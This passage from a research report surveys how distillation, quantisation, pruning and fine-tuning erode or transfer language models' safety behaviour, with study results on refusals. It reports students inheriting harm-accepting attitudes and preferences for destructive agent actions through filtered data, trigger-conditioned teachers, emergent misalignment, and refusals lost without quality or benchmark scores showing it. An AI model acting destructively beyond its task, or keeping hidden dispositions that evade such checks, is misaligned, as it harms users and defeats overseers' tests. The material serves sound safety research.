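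Distillation also made the Qwen2.5-7B students refuse harmful requests less often and the Granite students refuse them more often. On SORRY-Bench, the Qwen2.5-7B students of the three Qwen3-32B teachers complied with 40.7% to 48.9% of harmful requests, up from 34.1% before distillation. The Granite students complied with 22.1% to 24.6%, down from 32.7%. The Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher became much more careful in the trade-off scenarios but less likely to refuse a harmful request.

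This shows that a student can gain one kind of caution while losing the other. It does not rule out that training on science answers can transfer refusals, because the teachers refused about equally often and so had no difference in refusal rate to pass on to their students.

Distillation also reduced one model's tool use in a test of agents, which are models that act through software tools. Qwen2.5-7B called a tool in 99.1% of the test scenarios before distillation. That rate fell to 3.6% after it learned from the original Qwen3-32B's science answers, to 17.2% after it learned from the harm-avoiding teacher, and to 37.4% after it learned from the harm-accepting teacher. Granite stayed close to 100%. The science data included no tool use, and the student that called tools in only 3.6% of scenarios would look safe on any test that counts harmful tool calls.

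### What in the answers carries the attitude

Divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would choose different next words, made up about 2% of the answers. The forty most frequent for each teacher included articles, punctuation and formatting symbols, but no words about harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

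Tang and Yen masked these positions out of the training loss and measured the gap again. It fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 in Granite. Masking the same number of randomly chosen positions gave gaps of 27.1 and 26.1 points, so losing 2% of the training signal does not explain the drop. The Granite result is more convincing because 9.5 points is well below every unmasked Granite run, while 19.6 is within the range that different seeds produced in Qwen2.5-7B without masking.

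Much of the gap survived, perhaps because the definition counts only positions where the teachers' first choices differ. Masking leaves in the data the positions where both teachers have the same first choice but one gives a particular word a higher probability, and over thousands of answers that teacher will still produce the word more often.

Paraphrasing didn't remove the attitude either. The researchers had each of the three untrained students rewrite the Qwen3-32B teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often than the harm-accepting teacher's. The choice of rewriting model also affected the results. After Ministral, the least harm-avoiding of the three, rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance ended 10 to 27 points below its starting level, even when the answers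 originally came from the harm-avoiding teacher. Paraphrasing a dataset to clean it may therefore also pass on the paraphrasing model's attitude.

### When the teacher only scores

Tang and Yen also tested on-policy distillation. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite answered the same 6,943 questions themselves, and one of the Qwen3-32B teachers scored each token of their answers. Harm avoidance, averaged over three seeds, was as follows:

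| Scoring teacher | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Original | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 35.8% | 42.5% |

On-policy distillation transferred the teachers' attitude to harm unevenly. Compared with the original teacher, the harm-accepting teacher lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by 7.1 points, while the harm-avoiding teacher raised it by only 0.3. Differences between the teachers may partly explain this, since the harm-accepting one scored 26 points below the original and the harm-avoiding one only 6 above it. They can't fully explain it, because training on the same teachers' written answers had moved Qwen2.5-7B about 15 points down and 13 up. The on-policy runs also used a single untuned setting, so their smaller effects do not show that the method is inherently safer. Granite lost accuracy on science questions in every on-policy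 run, so its result is a poor example of successful distillation.

On-policy transfer was much stronger when teacher and student started from the same model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give harmful answers on other subjects, in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*. They trained each teacher on about 4,100 harmful answers of one kind, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. The students started from the original, well-behaved model and trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 subjects.

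An automatic judge scored each of the teachers' answers for safety and truthfulness, and the researchers discarded those that scored 60 or below out of 100. In the final tests, an answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent and scored below 30, so by that standard the training data should have contained no misaligned answers. Even so, the Qwen3-14B students gave misaligned answers 27.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' text, compared with 49.8% for the teachers. Training the students to match the teachers' full probabilities on that text raised the figure to 39.7%, and on-policy distillation gave 38.9%. Llama and OLMo models with seven or eight billion weights showed much the same pattern.

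On-policy training might simply have reinforced bad answers that the student occasionally wrote by chance. To check, Askin and colleagues removed the misaligned answers, 15% to 20% of all the student's answers, before each update. The student became just as misaligned as it did without the filter.

The choice of prompts made a large difference. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the misaligned teachers 83.3%. On-policy distillation raised the student's rate to 67.2% with the broad prompts but only to 24.5% with competition mathematics problems, even though the mathematics set had about six times as many examples. Mathematics still transferred some misalignment, even when the text consisted of the problems' own reference solutions and the teacher supplied only its probabilities. In that case, the student reached 21.8%.

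The amount of misalignment the student acquired depended on the prompts and the text, while the teacher determined its kind. For example, Askin and colleagues had a Qwen3-14B teacher, which had learned harmful medical tutoring, score answers written by a model that had learned harmful sports summaries. The student's misalignment rate was 51.7%, close to the 52.8% it reached when a medical-tutoring model wrote the answers. In both cases, the rate was highest on medical questions.

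Distillation also transferred good behaviour. When the researchers distilled misaligned students from a well-behaved teacher on the broad prompts, all three methods reduced misalignment almost to its original level. However, these students had been through extensive safety training before they were misaligned. They may have recovered an earlier disposition, which could be easier than acquiring one for the first time.

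### Agents trained on sanitised records

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* describes a teacher model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, that learned to prefer deletion by training on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that never called for deletion, such as recording the results of a load test. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns such as "remov" and "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

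They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could destroy something or take a reversible step like archiving it. In a second version, the tools actually ran and the agent could investigate before acting. Two controls came from teachers without the preference. One had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

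| Model | Destructive choice first, plan only | Destructive choice first, tools running | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible tools | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls explain part of the results in the first column. Training on short plans makes a student commit to an action at once, and sometimes that action is destructive. Once the agents could investigate, both controls chose a destructive action first about as rarely as the original model, but the student of the deleting teacher still did so in a quarter of episodes.

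The three training runs averaged 35.5% but varied widely, at 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8%. When the researchers added a language model to audit the filtered data, it removed one plan out of 1,200, and retraining without that plan raised the weakest run from 8.8% to 27.8%. A single run is therefore a poor guide to how much of the preference will transfer. The evidence for transfer to another model family is weaker still. Qwen2.5-7B students averaged 25.5% against an original rate of 16.2%, but one of the three fell to 3.6%.

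Students whose default preference had changed mostly still obeyed explicit bans on destruction. When the prompt forbade it, for example because of a legal hold, they acted destructively 0% to 3% of the time in nearly every configuration.

The same study includes a rare test of a conditional disposition. Another teacher learned to choose destruction only when a trigger phrase appeared. It chose destruction in 18% to 64% of cases with the phrase, depending on the run, and in 6% to 12% of cases without it. Its students did not inherit this behaviour, with changes of at most one percentage point. This result is only suggestive, because the teacher had learned the rule less firmly than the first teacher had learned its general preference.

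### More data make the trait easier to see

Commercial transfer sets are far larger than 400 plans. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, measured the effect of increasing the amount of teacher-made data. They again used number sequences and animal preferences, with a matching control student for each amount of data.

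The teacher's favourite animal gained more than every other animal in only two of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, but in 14 with 40,000. The smaller sets often produced a preference for a similar animal instead, such as lions when the teacher favoured tigers. A team that tests a small sample first could therefore see a weak or misdirected effect and wrongly conclude that the full dataset is safe.

Dong and colleagues also gave a teacher a system prompt to be evil and had it write only numbers. They then asked its students 300 open questions, to be answered in ten words or fewer. Three language-model judges rated 2.0% of a control student's answers unsafe. The rate was 10.7% after training on 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. Five people who rated the answers without knowing which student wrote them found a similar rise, from 3.3% to 38.0%. Yet the students' probability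 of opening with a word such as "Sorry" in reply to a harmful request hardly changed. This measure covers only the opening of an answer, and a team that relied on it would have missed the rise in unsafe answers.

It is less certain that transfer grows with more examples when the data are ordinary tasks. When solutions to grade-school mathematics problems replaced the numbers, an animal preference transferred about equally strongly with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. With general instructions and answers, the effect grew by more than a third between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

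Masking is also a weaker safeguard with larger datasets. Leaving out the first token in each example where the teacher and the original model diverged cut the effect by 45% with 10,000 examples, but by only 16% with 60,000.

### Choosing a teacher and a transfer set

Researchers have used filtered or unrelated data to pass on dispositions that include a readiness to accept harm, a preference for deletion and a broad tendency to give harmful answers. There is less evidence for passing on good dispositions, and it comes mainly from Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding teacher and Askin and colleagues' realigned students. In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher an exaggerated trait. Milder differences between two commercial models would probably leave smaller traces.

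Refusal scores did not distinguish Tang and Yen's two teachers, so a team should also test candidate teachers on decisions where caution means giving something up. It should then distil a trial student from each of at least two teachers. Comparing the trial students separates the teacher's influence from the effect of training on the task, provided the team uses several seeds and about as much data as it plans to use for the final student.

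If the teacher that solves problems best has a disposition the team does not want, mixing in another teacher's answers can help. Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, and Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 47.4%, about the same as when it trained only on the original teacher's answers. Granite needed three-quarters of the answers replaced. Restricting the transfer set to mathematics should also limit how much of an unwanted disposition the student absorbs, but it would limit a wanted one in the same way.

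Refusals may not transfer this way, because a teacher that declines pathogen requests and one that grants them may write the same science solution. A cautious teacher might therefore make the team's cheaper model a more careful agent without making it refuse pathogen requests, so the transfer set should still include such requests with the teacher's refusals.

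## Compressing a model without losing rare behaviours

Compression adds error to a model that already behaves as its makers want, so they need to know which behaviours that error will disturb. This depends on how many bits they keep per weight, which method they use, what calibration text they give it, and how many weights they remove.

The size of the rounding error depends largely on the number of bits per weight. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 8 gigabytes at 8 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A simple quantiser splits the weights into small groups and spaces the permitted values evenly over each group's range. Each group gets 256 values at 8 bits but 16 at 4 bits, which makes the gaps between values, and therefore the largest possible rounding error, 17 times as large.

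Some compression methods use no calibration text. Round-to-nearest replaces each weight with the closest permitted value, and magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. The 8-bit and 4-bit options in the bitsandbytes library work from the weights alone. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has a common 4-bit format called Q4_K_M that uses calibration statistics only if the user supplies them. GPTQ and AWQ need calibration text, as do the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT.

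### What the calibration text leaves unprotected

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, describe GPTQ's objective as one that quantisation and pruning share, applied to one layer at a time:

min over Ŵ of ‖WX − ŴX‖²

Let E = Ŵ − W be the error in the weights, and let X again hold the layer's inputs on the calibration text. The aim is to minimise ‖EX‖². If the calibration inputs have no component in some direction u, then uᵀX = 0, and adding any multiple of uᵀ to a row of Ŵ leaves ‖EX‖² unchanged. The layer's response to u can therefore change freely, like the second weight in the earlier linear example.

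A quantisation method that uses calibration data can push error into directions that the data never exercises. Suppose a layer computes 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂, its weights must be rounded to whole numbers, and every calibration input is (1, 1), so the original output is 0.8. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0, so the output becomes 0. GPTQ, roughly, rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. It would round the first weight to 0, raise the second to 0.8 and round that to 1. The output is then 1, which reduces the error from 0.8 to 0.2. But on the rare input (1, −1), the original layer and the round-to-nearest version both output 0, while the GPTQ version outputs −1.

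In pruning, the error in a weight can be as large as the weight itself. Wanda, for example, scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input on calibration text, and removes the lowest-scoring weights first. A weight of 2.0 on a feature with a norm of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 on a feature with a norm of 1 scores 0.1, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. This is the right choice for the calibration text because it changes the output less. But if the first feature equals 5 on a dangerous request, removing its weight changes the output there by 2.0 × 5 = 10.

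A few relevant calibration examples could save such a weight. The norm is the square root of the sum of the feature's squared values over all calibration tokens. In the usual sample of 262,144 tokens, a feature that always equals 1 has a norm of 512, so a weight of 0.1 on it scores 51.2. If the rare feature equals 5 on k tokens and zero on the rest, the weight of 2.0 on it scores 10√k, which exceeds 51.2 once k reaches 27. A single dangerous request and its refusal could supply that many tokens.

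### The weights behind refusal

Researchers first documented this kind of uneven damage in image classifiers. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruned classifiers could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while doing much worse on a small subset of classes and images. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a chat model's safety depended on a small share of its weights, and that removing those weights destroyed refusals but left general ability largely intact.

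Sparing those weights during compression may not be enough. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weight matrices from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts to see which ones were responsible for refusals. Most of the refusal behaviour came with the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and the middle blocks of the network mattered disproportionately. But adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks' contributions do not simply add up. Kadadekar found that the neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as other neurons, but this excess error did not distinguish the models that silently lost refusals from those that kept them.

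### Refusal rates after quantisation

Compressing a model to 8 bits mostly preserves its refusal rate but not its individual answers. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 8-bit versions of three small chat models with the 16-bit originals. When each model was forced to begin with the first words of a compliant answer, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit answers matched the original answers word for word, and an automatic judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes largely cancelled out, and no model's compliance rate changed significantly.

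The same cancelling affects the results of Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*. They ran 100 harmful prompts through six models and counted the verdicts that changed between refusal and compliance, and the refusals that were lost. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of refusals gained. Each cell below gives refusals lost, then refusals gained.

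| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% of weights removed | 20% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

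Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically degrades guardrails, but the models gained more refusals than they lost in 12 of the 24 cases and lost more than they gained in only six. They also measured refusals crudely, counting any answer that contained a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous". Still, a team that cares about one rare request can't rely on a steady average refusal rate, because the refusal of that request may be among those lost.

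Quantising a model to 8 bits may also weaken its refusals. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by sampling its answers at a high temperature. The original model complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, an 8-bit AWQ version with 39.1% and a 4-bit one with 42.4%.

Below 8 bits, the outcome depends on the combination of model and method. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, put 1,067 questions that call for caution to quantised versions of two models. A language-model judge, which agreed with human raters 92% of the time, found these shares of safe answers:

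| Method | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which keeps some important parts of the model at higher precision, caused no loss of safety in Llama but was the worst 4-bit method for Mistral. Human raters confirmed the Llama result, judging 7.8% of answers unsafe with QUIK and 7.4% with the original model. Llama gave safer answers when compressed to 2 bits with AQLM than to 4 bits with QuIP#.

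Kadadekar found a larger gap between methods in six models of up to seven billion weights. In llama.cpp's formats, refusal rates, as measured by a judge model, changed by at most 2.7 percentage points at a nominal 4 bits or more. The largest changes were 8.2 points at 3 bits and 16.4 at 2 bits. With AWQ and GPTQ, both at 4 bits, the largest changes were 56.8 and 51.4 points, respectively.

Even results for the same model and method conflict. In Kadadekar's study, Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points less often after AWQ and 20.9 points less often after GPTQ. Kaya found that the same model's compliance did not change significantly after AWQ and fell by 5.2 points after GPTQ. Kaya used jailbreak prompts rather than plain requests and compressed the model with different software, and either difference could explain the conflict.

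### Why two 4-bit versions can behave differently

Kaya also tested whether refusals respond to the size of the rounding error or to its pattern. Two effects were clear at 4 bits with round-to-nearest. When forced to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, the quantised Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original. When free to start its own answers, the quantised Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

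Kaya then built other versions of each model with errors the same size as the rounding error E. One reversed the sign of E, giving weights W − E. Three shuffled the errors within each small group of weights, and three replaced them with random noise. The table shows the change in compliance in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
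|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Halving or doubling the real error changed compliance almost in proportion. A first-order approximation, Δ ≈ g · E, predicts all of these results, where Δ is the change in compliance, g is the sensitivity of compliance to each weight, and E is the rounding error. Reversing E reverses Δ, and unrelated errors have no effect on average. Individual random errors still moved Llama's compliance by up to 7.3 points, and the three shuffled versions averaged about half the real effect, so the error's size and general structure may also contribute. But on this evidence, whether a 4-bit model complies more or less depends mainly on how its rounding error happens to align with the weight directions that affect refusal.

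Each quantiser produces a different E. AWQ reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M did not reproduce it in either model. Q4_K_M's slightly larger bit budget does not explain this, because another format with the same 5 bits per weight still made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant. The study covers only three small models, and the size of the effect on the forced-start test is uncertain. Qwen2.5-3B's increase on that test was 6.2 points according to the automatic judge and 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels (95% interval 6 to 33).

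### Removing weights and layers

Removing whole layers does much more damage than the light magnitude pruning that Li and colleagues tested. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed 12.5% to 25% of the layers in four chat models with one to two billion weights. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. The damage was easy to notice, because the models also kept at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and in calling software tools.

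Teams usually retrain a compressed model briefly, and whether its refusals return depends on the retraining data. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on an even mixture that included refusals largely restored this pattern. Retraining on a planned mixture without safety data left the model refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues also reported a balanced score, which averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The model retrained without safety data kept 99% of the original score, even though its refusals of unsafe prompts had almost halved.

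Pruning can also make a model safer if the calibration data are chosen for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) computed Wanda scores separately on a model's own safe and unsafe answers, then removed weights that scored high on the unsafe answers and low on the safe ones. Removing about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights cut its unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%. However, refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found that pruning away harmful output came with more refusals in aligned models, but with fewer in models without alignment training.

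### Scores that cannot stand in for refusal tests

Several of the silent losses in Kadadekar's study came with better quality scores. After GPTQ, Llama-3.2-1B scored 8.5 points higher on BERTScore, which measures how close answers are in meaning to reference answers, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points. Kadadekar compared every quality measure with every safety measure, 36 pairs in all. In each pair, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no single rule could predict safety scores from quality scores across models.

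Likelihood, the probability a model gives to reference text, is no better a guide. When Kaya added only half the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, likelihood probably fell too little for a perplexity check to detect, yet the model's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already dropped by 5.8 points. Conversely, the 4-bit format that reduced Qwen2.5-3B's likelihood the most had no significant effect on its forced-start behaviour.

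A poor quality score after compression can be a sign that a model has also lost rare behaviours. In Kadadekar's study, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusals after quantization with AWQ and GPTQ, so a quality check would have revealed a problem. But a good score is not enough to conclude that rare behaviours survived.

Some safety scores also fail to detect a lost behaviour. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of whether a model can pick the safe answer. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to Llama-3.1-8B and to a version with the internal mechanism for refusal deliberately removed. Both scored 73.9%, but on open questions the original answered safely 93.1% of the time and the altered version 63.3%. A compressed model could therefore stop refusing altogether while its SafetyBench score stayed the same.

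### How much the choice of calibration text matters

For general ability, calibration text matters more in pruning than in quantisation. Williams and Aletras compressed nine older models with text from five sources, drawing ten samples from each. After SparseGPT removed half of one LLaMA model's weights, the model's accuracy on a reading test ranged from 66.4% to 73.0% across samples from a single source. The choice of source changed average accuracy by up to 3.6 points, but typically by about 0.2 points with one of the two quantisation methods.

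Newer models seem even less sensitive to the choice of calibration text. In *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024), Paglieri, Dash and colleagues calibrated quantisers on random punctuation. This clearly harmed OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022, but not Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral or Command-R. Text in other languages also made little difference to these four, and calibrating on a test's own questions did not significantly improve the score. The researchers found that the newer models' activations had less extreme outliers and varied little with the text. However, *LLMC* (2024) measured a small benefit from well-matched calibration text, which lowered perplexity by about 0.2.

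These four results concern perplexity and accuracy, not refusal. They suggest that a poor calibration sample is less likely to ruin a modern model, but a model could keep its scores on both measures even if the sample missed the few directions that matter for refusing a pathogen request. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, identify the effect of calibration data on alignment as an open question.

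The choice of data clearly matters when a quantisation method also trains on it. Chen and colleagues quantised Llama-2-7B-Chat with AQLM, which fine-tunes the model during quantisation, using sets of ten examples. The original model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. The 4-bit version complied with 18.5% after ten harmless examples and 77.4% after ten harmful ones. Because AQLM combines quantisation with fine-tuning, these figures don't show how much of the damage came from rounding.

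### Adding an alignment term

Wee and colleagues changed the objective itself. Their method adjusts transformations that leave a full-precision model's output unchanged but make its weights and signals easier to round. It chooses them by minimising

loss = D(chat ‖ quantised) − α · D(base ‖ quantised)

D is again the KL divergence, "chat" is the original chat model, and "base" is its pre-trained version, which had not yet learned to refuse. The first term keeps the quantised model close to the chat model, while the second pushes it away from the base model. To reduce noise, the method computes the first term on the chat model's 500 most likely tokens and the second on the 500 tokens where chat and base differ most.

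The second term can reward overshooting the chat model. Suppose a response has only two possible openings, one of which is a refusal, and the chat model refuses with probability 0.9 and the base model with 0.5. With α = 1, and leaving out a constant, the loss is −0.88 for a quantised model that matches the chat model and −1.84 for one that refuses with probability 0.99. The loss keeps falling as the probability of refusal approaches 1, although the paper's appendix states that an exact match is optimal. When Wee and colleagues applied both terms to the whole vocabulary with α = 1, perplexity rose to about 69,000. Restricting the tokens kept it near 8.4, and they chose α = 0.75.

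The method needs the chat model, its base version and 128 samples of encyclopedia text, but no harmful prompts. On Llama-2-7B it took about 26 minutes on one data-centre processor, compared with 22 for the method it builds on. With weights and activations both quantised to 4 bits, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score from 57.5 to 60.1, compared with 62.6 for the unquantised model. The gain was 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B.

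Those gains are weak evidence about refusal, given what SafetyBench does not measure. Wee and colleagues also report better resistance to harmful prompts for Qwen2-7B, which is more relevant. But encyclopedia text does not exercise refusal, so the alignment term affects the model's response to a pathogen request only through weights that ordinary text also uses. Other methods, such as *Q-realign* (2026), realign the model during quantisation.

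### The order of decisions

A team compressing a model should first measure how often the original refuses the requests that matter, using many wordings of each. If an 8-bit version fits the hardware, the team should use it, because the evidence of harm is weakest at 8 bits. If only 4 bits will fit, the team should build several candidates with different methods and compare each with the original on the same prompts. Q4_K_M is a reasonable first candidate, given its record in both Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, but one of six Q4_K_M versions failed Kadadekar's wider set of safety checks. If a candidate refuses more often than the original, the team should also test it on harmless requests.

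If a compression method uses calibration text, adding a few dozen of the relevant requests with the original model's refusals takes almost no extra work. Based on the Wanda arithmetic, even a small number of these examples could protect a weight, though none of these studies tested this directly. The examples should use the same chat format as the deployed model. If the method also fine-tunes the model, its data is also training data, which is another reason to include refusals.

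Pruning should come last, when quantisation alone does not shrink the model enough. In Williams and Aletras's tests, average scores fell by only about a point under 4-bit quantisation, but by up to 12 points when they removed half the weights. A team that removes layers should plan to retrain the model with refusals in the training data. An alignment term is also worth testing if the base model is available.

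The final test has to use the exact file that will be deployed. A new version of the quantiser, a different group size or a new calibration sample can change the rounding errors, so earlier refusal results may no longer apply.

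## Continuing to train on data that leave the behaviour out

Unlike compression, further training is meant to change a model's weights. In an early demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to single-digit numbers, then trained it only on adding two. The new sums didn't contradict the old ones, but the network soon got the old ones wrong.

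In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples removed its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless instructions also weakened them, though less.

Later studies mostly find an effect in the same direction but differ on its size. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) treats it as a known problem that fine-tuning for a specialist domain substantially lowers a model's refusal rate. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned one model on harmless instructions, its compliance with harmful requests more than tripled. But *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found only modest damage from the benign datasets that earlier studies had used. A moderation tool also flagged some examples in those datasets, so part of the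 damage may have come from data that were not entirely benign.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the network that routes harmful requests to refusals. On this account, refusals are easy to lose but also easy to recover, because only the routing is damaged. This raises the question of how long the rest of the behaviour survives after the model stops showing it.

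### Two timescales of forgetting

The grammar experiment by Luo and colleagues gives the clearest measurements. The grammar builds each sequence as a tree, starting from one hidden symbol. Each symbol expands into two, so four rounds produce 16 visible symbols. In the main runs, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. The researchers trained transformers on the whole grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only three of each symbol's six expansions. These sequences were all valid under the old grammar, so the models had no new expansions to learn and only had to drop old ones.

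During this second stage, the researchers measured three things:

- They had the model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted expansion.
- They replaced a kept expansion in a sequence with a deleted one of the same meaning, then compared the model's internal state before and after the swap. A similarity of 1 means that the model still treats the two as equivalent.
- They tested how well the model predicted the last symbol when the earlier part of the sequence used deleted expansions.

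The deleted expansions quickly disappeared from the model's writing, first at the bottom of the tree and last at the top. The internal similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. At about the same point, the model became worse at predicting from contexts that contained deleted expansions.

The two losses have different causes, and the learning rate η affects them differently. The optimiser Adam rescales its updates so that each one changes a weight by roughly η, however large the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight the same way, the steps add up. If the direction varies at random from batch to batch, most of the steps cancel out. After t steps, the weight has moved by about

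ηt under a steady push, or η√t under random noise

Moving a weight by a distance d therefore takes d/η steps in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. Halving the learning rate η doubles the number of steps in the first case and quadruples it in the second. If a behaviour disappeared after 1,000 steps and its internal representation after 1,000,000, halving the rate would delay these losses to 2,000 and 4,000,000 steps.

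Luo and colleagues tested this with three learning rates (η) spanning a factor of ten. The curves for the behaviour coincided when they rescaled time in proportion to η, and the curves for the representation coincided when they used η². They also changed the training loss to ignore symbols that the model had already suppressed beyond a set margin. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted expansions further, but its representations deteriorated as quickly as before. This slow deterioration therefore seems to come from random drift rather than continued suppression.

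A lower learning rate is therefore unlikely to preserve a behaviour that the new data push against. At half the rate, the new task will probably also take about twice as long to learn, and by then the model will have suppressed the behaviour just as thoroughly. However, the behaviour should be easier to restore. In the example above, 1,000 steps at the original rate are 0.1% of the way to losing the representation, while 2,000 steps at half the rate are 0.05% of the way.

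### The same pattern in natural language

The researchers repeated the test on an eight-layer transformer trained on a mixture of English and French passages, then continued training it on English alone. Well before 100 steps, the model had almost stopped writing French. To test whether it could still process the meaning of French text, they compared its internal states for coherent French sentences with those for the same sentences with their tokens shuffled. The two sets of states became more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was then losing this ability.

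When the researchers put French back into the training data before that point, the model recovered the language immediately, even though it had stopped writing in it. After that point, the model relearned French much less readily. The results were similar when they trained on French alone, and when they used a model trained on English and Turkish.

The bilingual test is a closer analogue of a missing refusal than the grammar is, because the English data contained no French passages to continue. In the grammar, the new data trained the model directly against the deleted expansions by always showing a kept one in their place. The bilingual model still soon became worse at continuing French text in French, although its ability to use a French context to predict English lasted longer.

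The gap between the timescales was smaller here than in the grammar, and it may be smaller still in other settings. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two code-writing models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use particular formatting conventions. They saw a similar gap only in limited cases, and they did not test refusals. If a model stops refusing after a short fine-tuning run, its developers have some reason to expect that the refusals can be recovered, but the number of steps alone does not establish this.

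### Why some harmless data do more damage

Harmless datasets differ in how much they affect refusal, even when none of their examples exercise it. One likely reason is that some datasets' answers are further than others' from what the model would have written itself.

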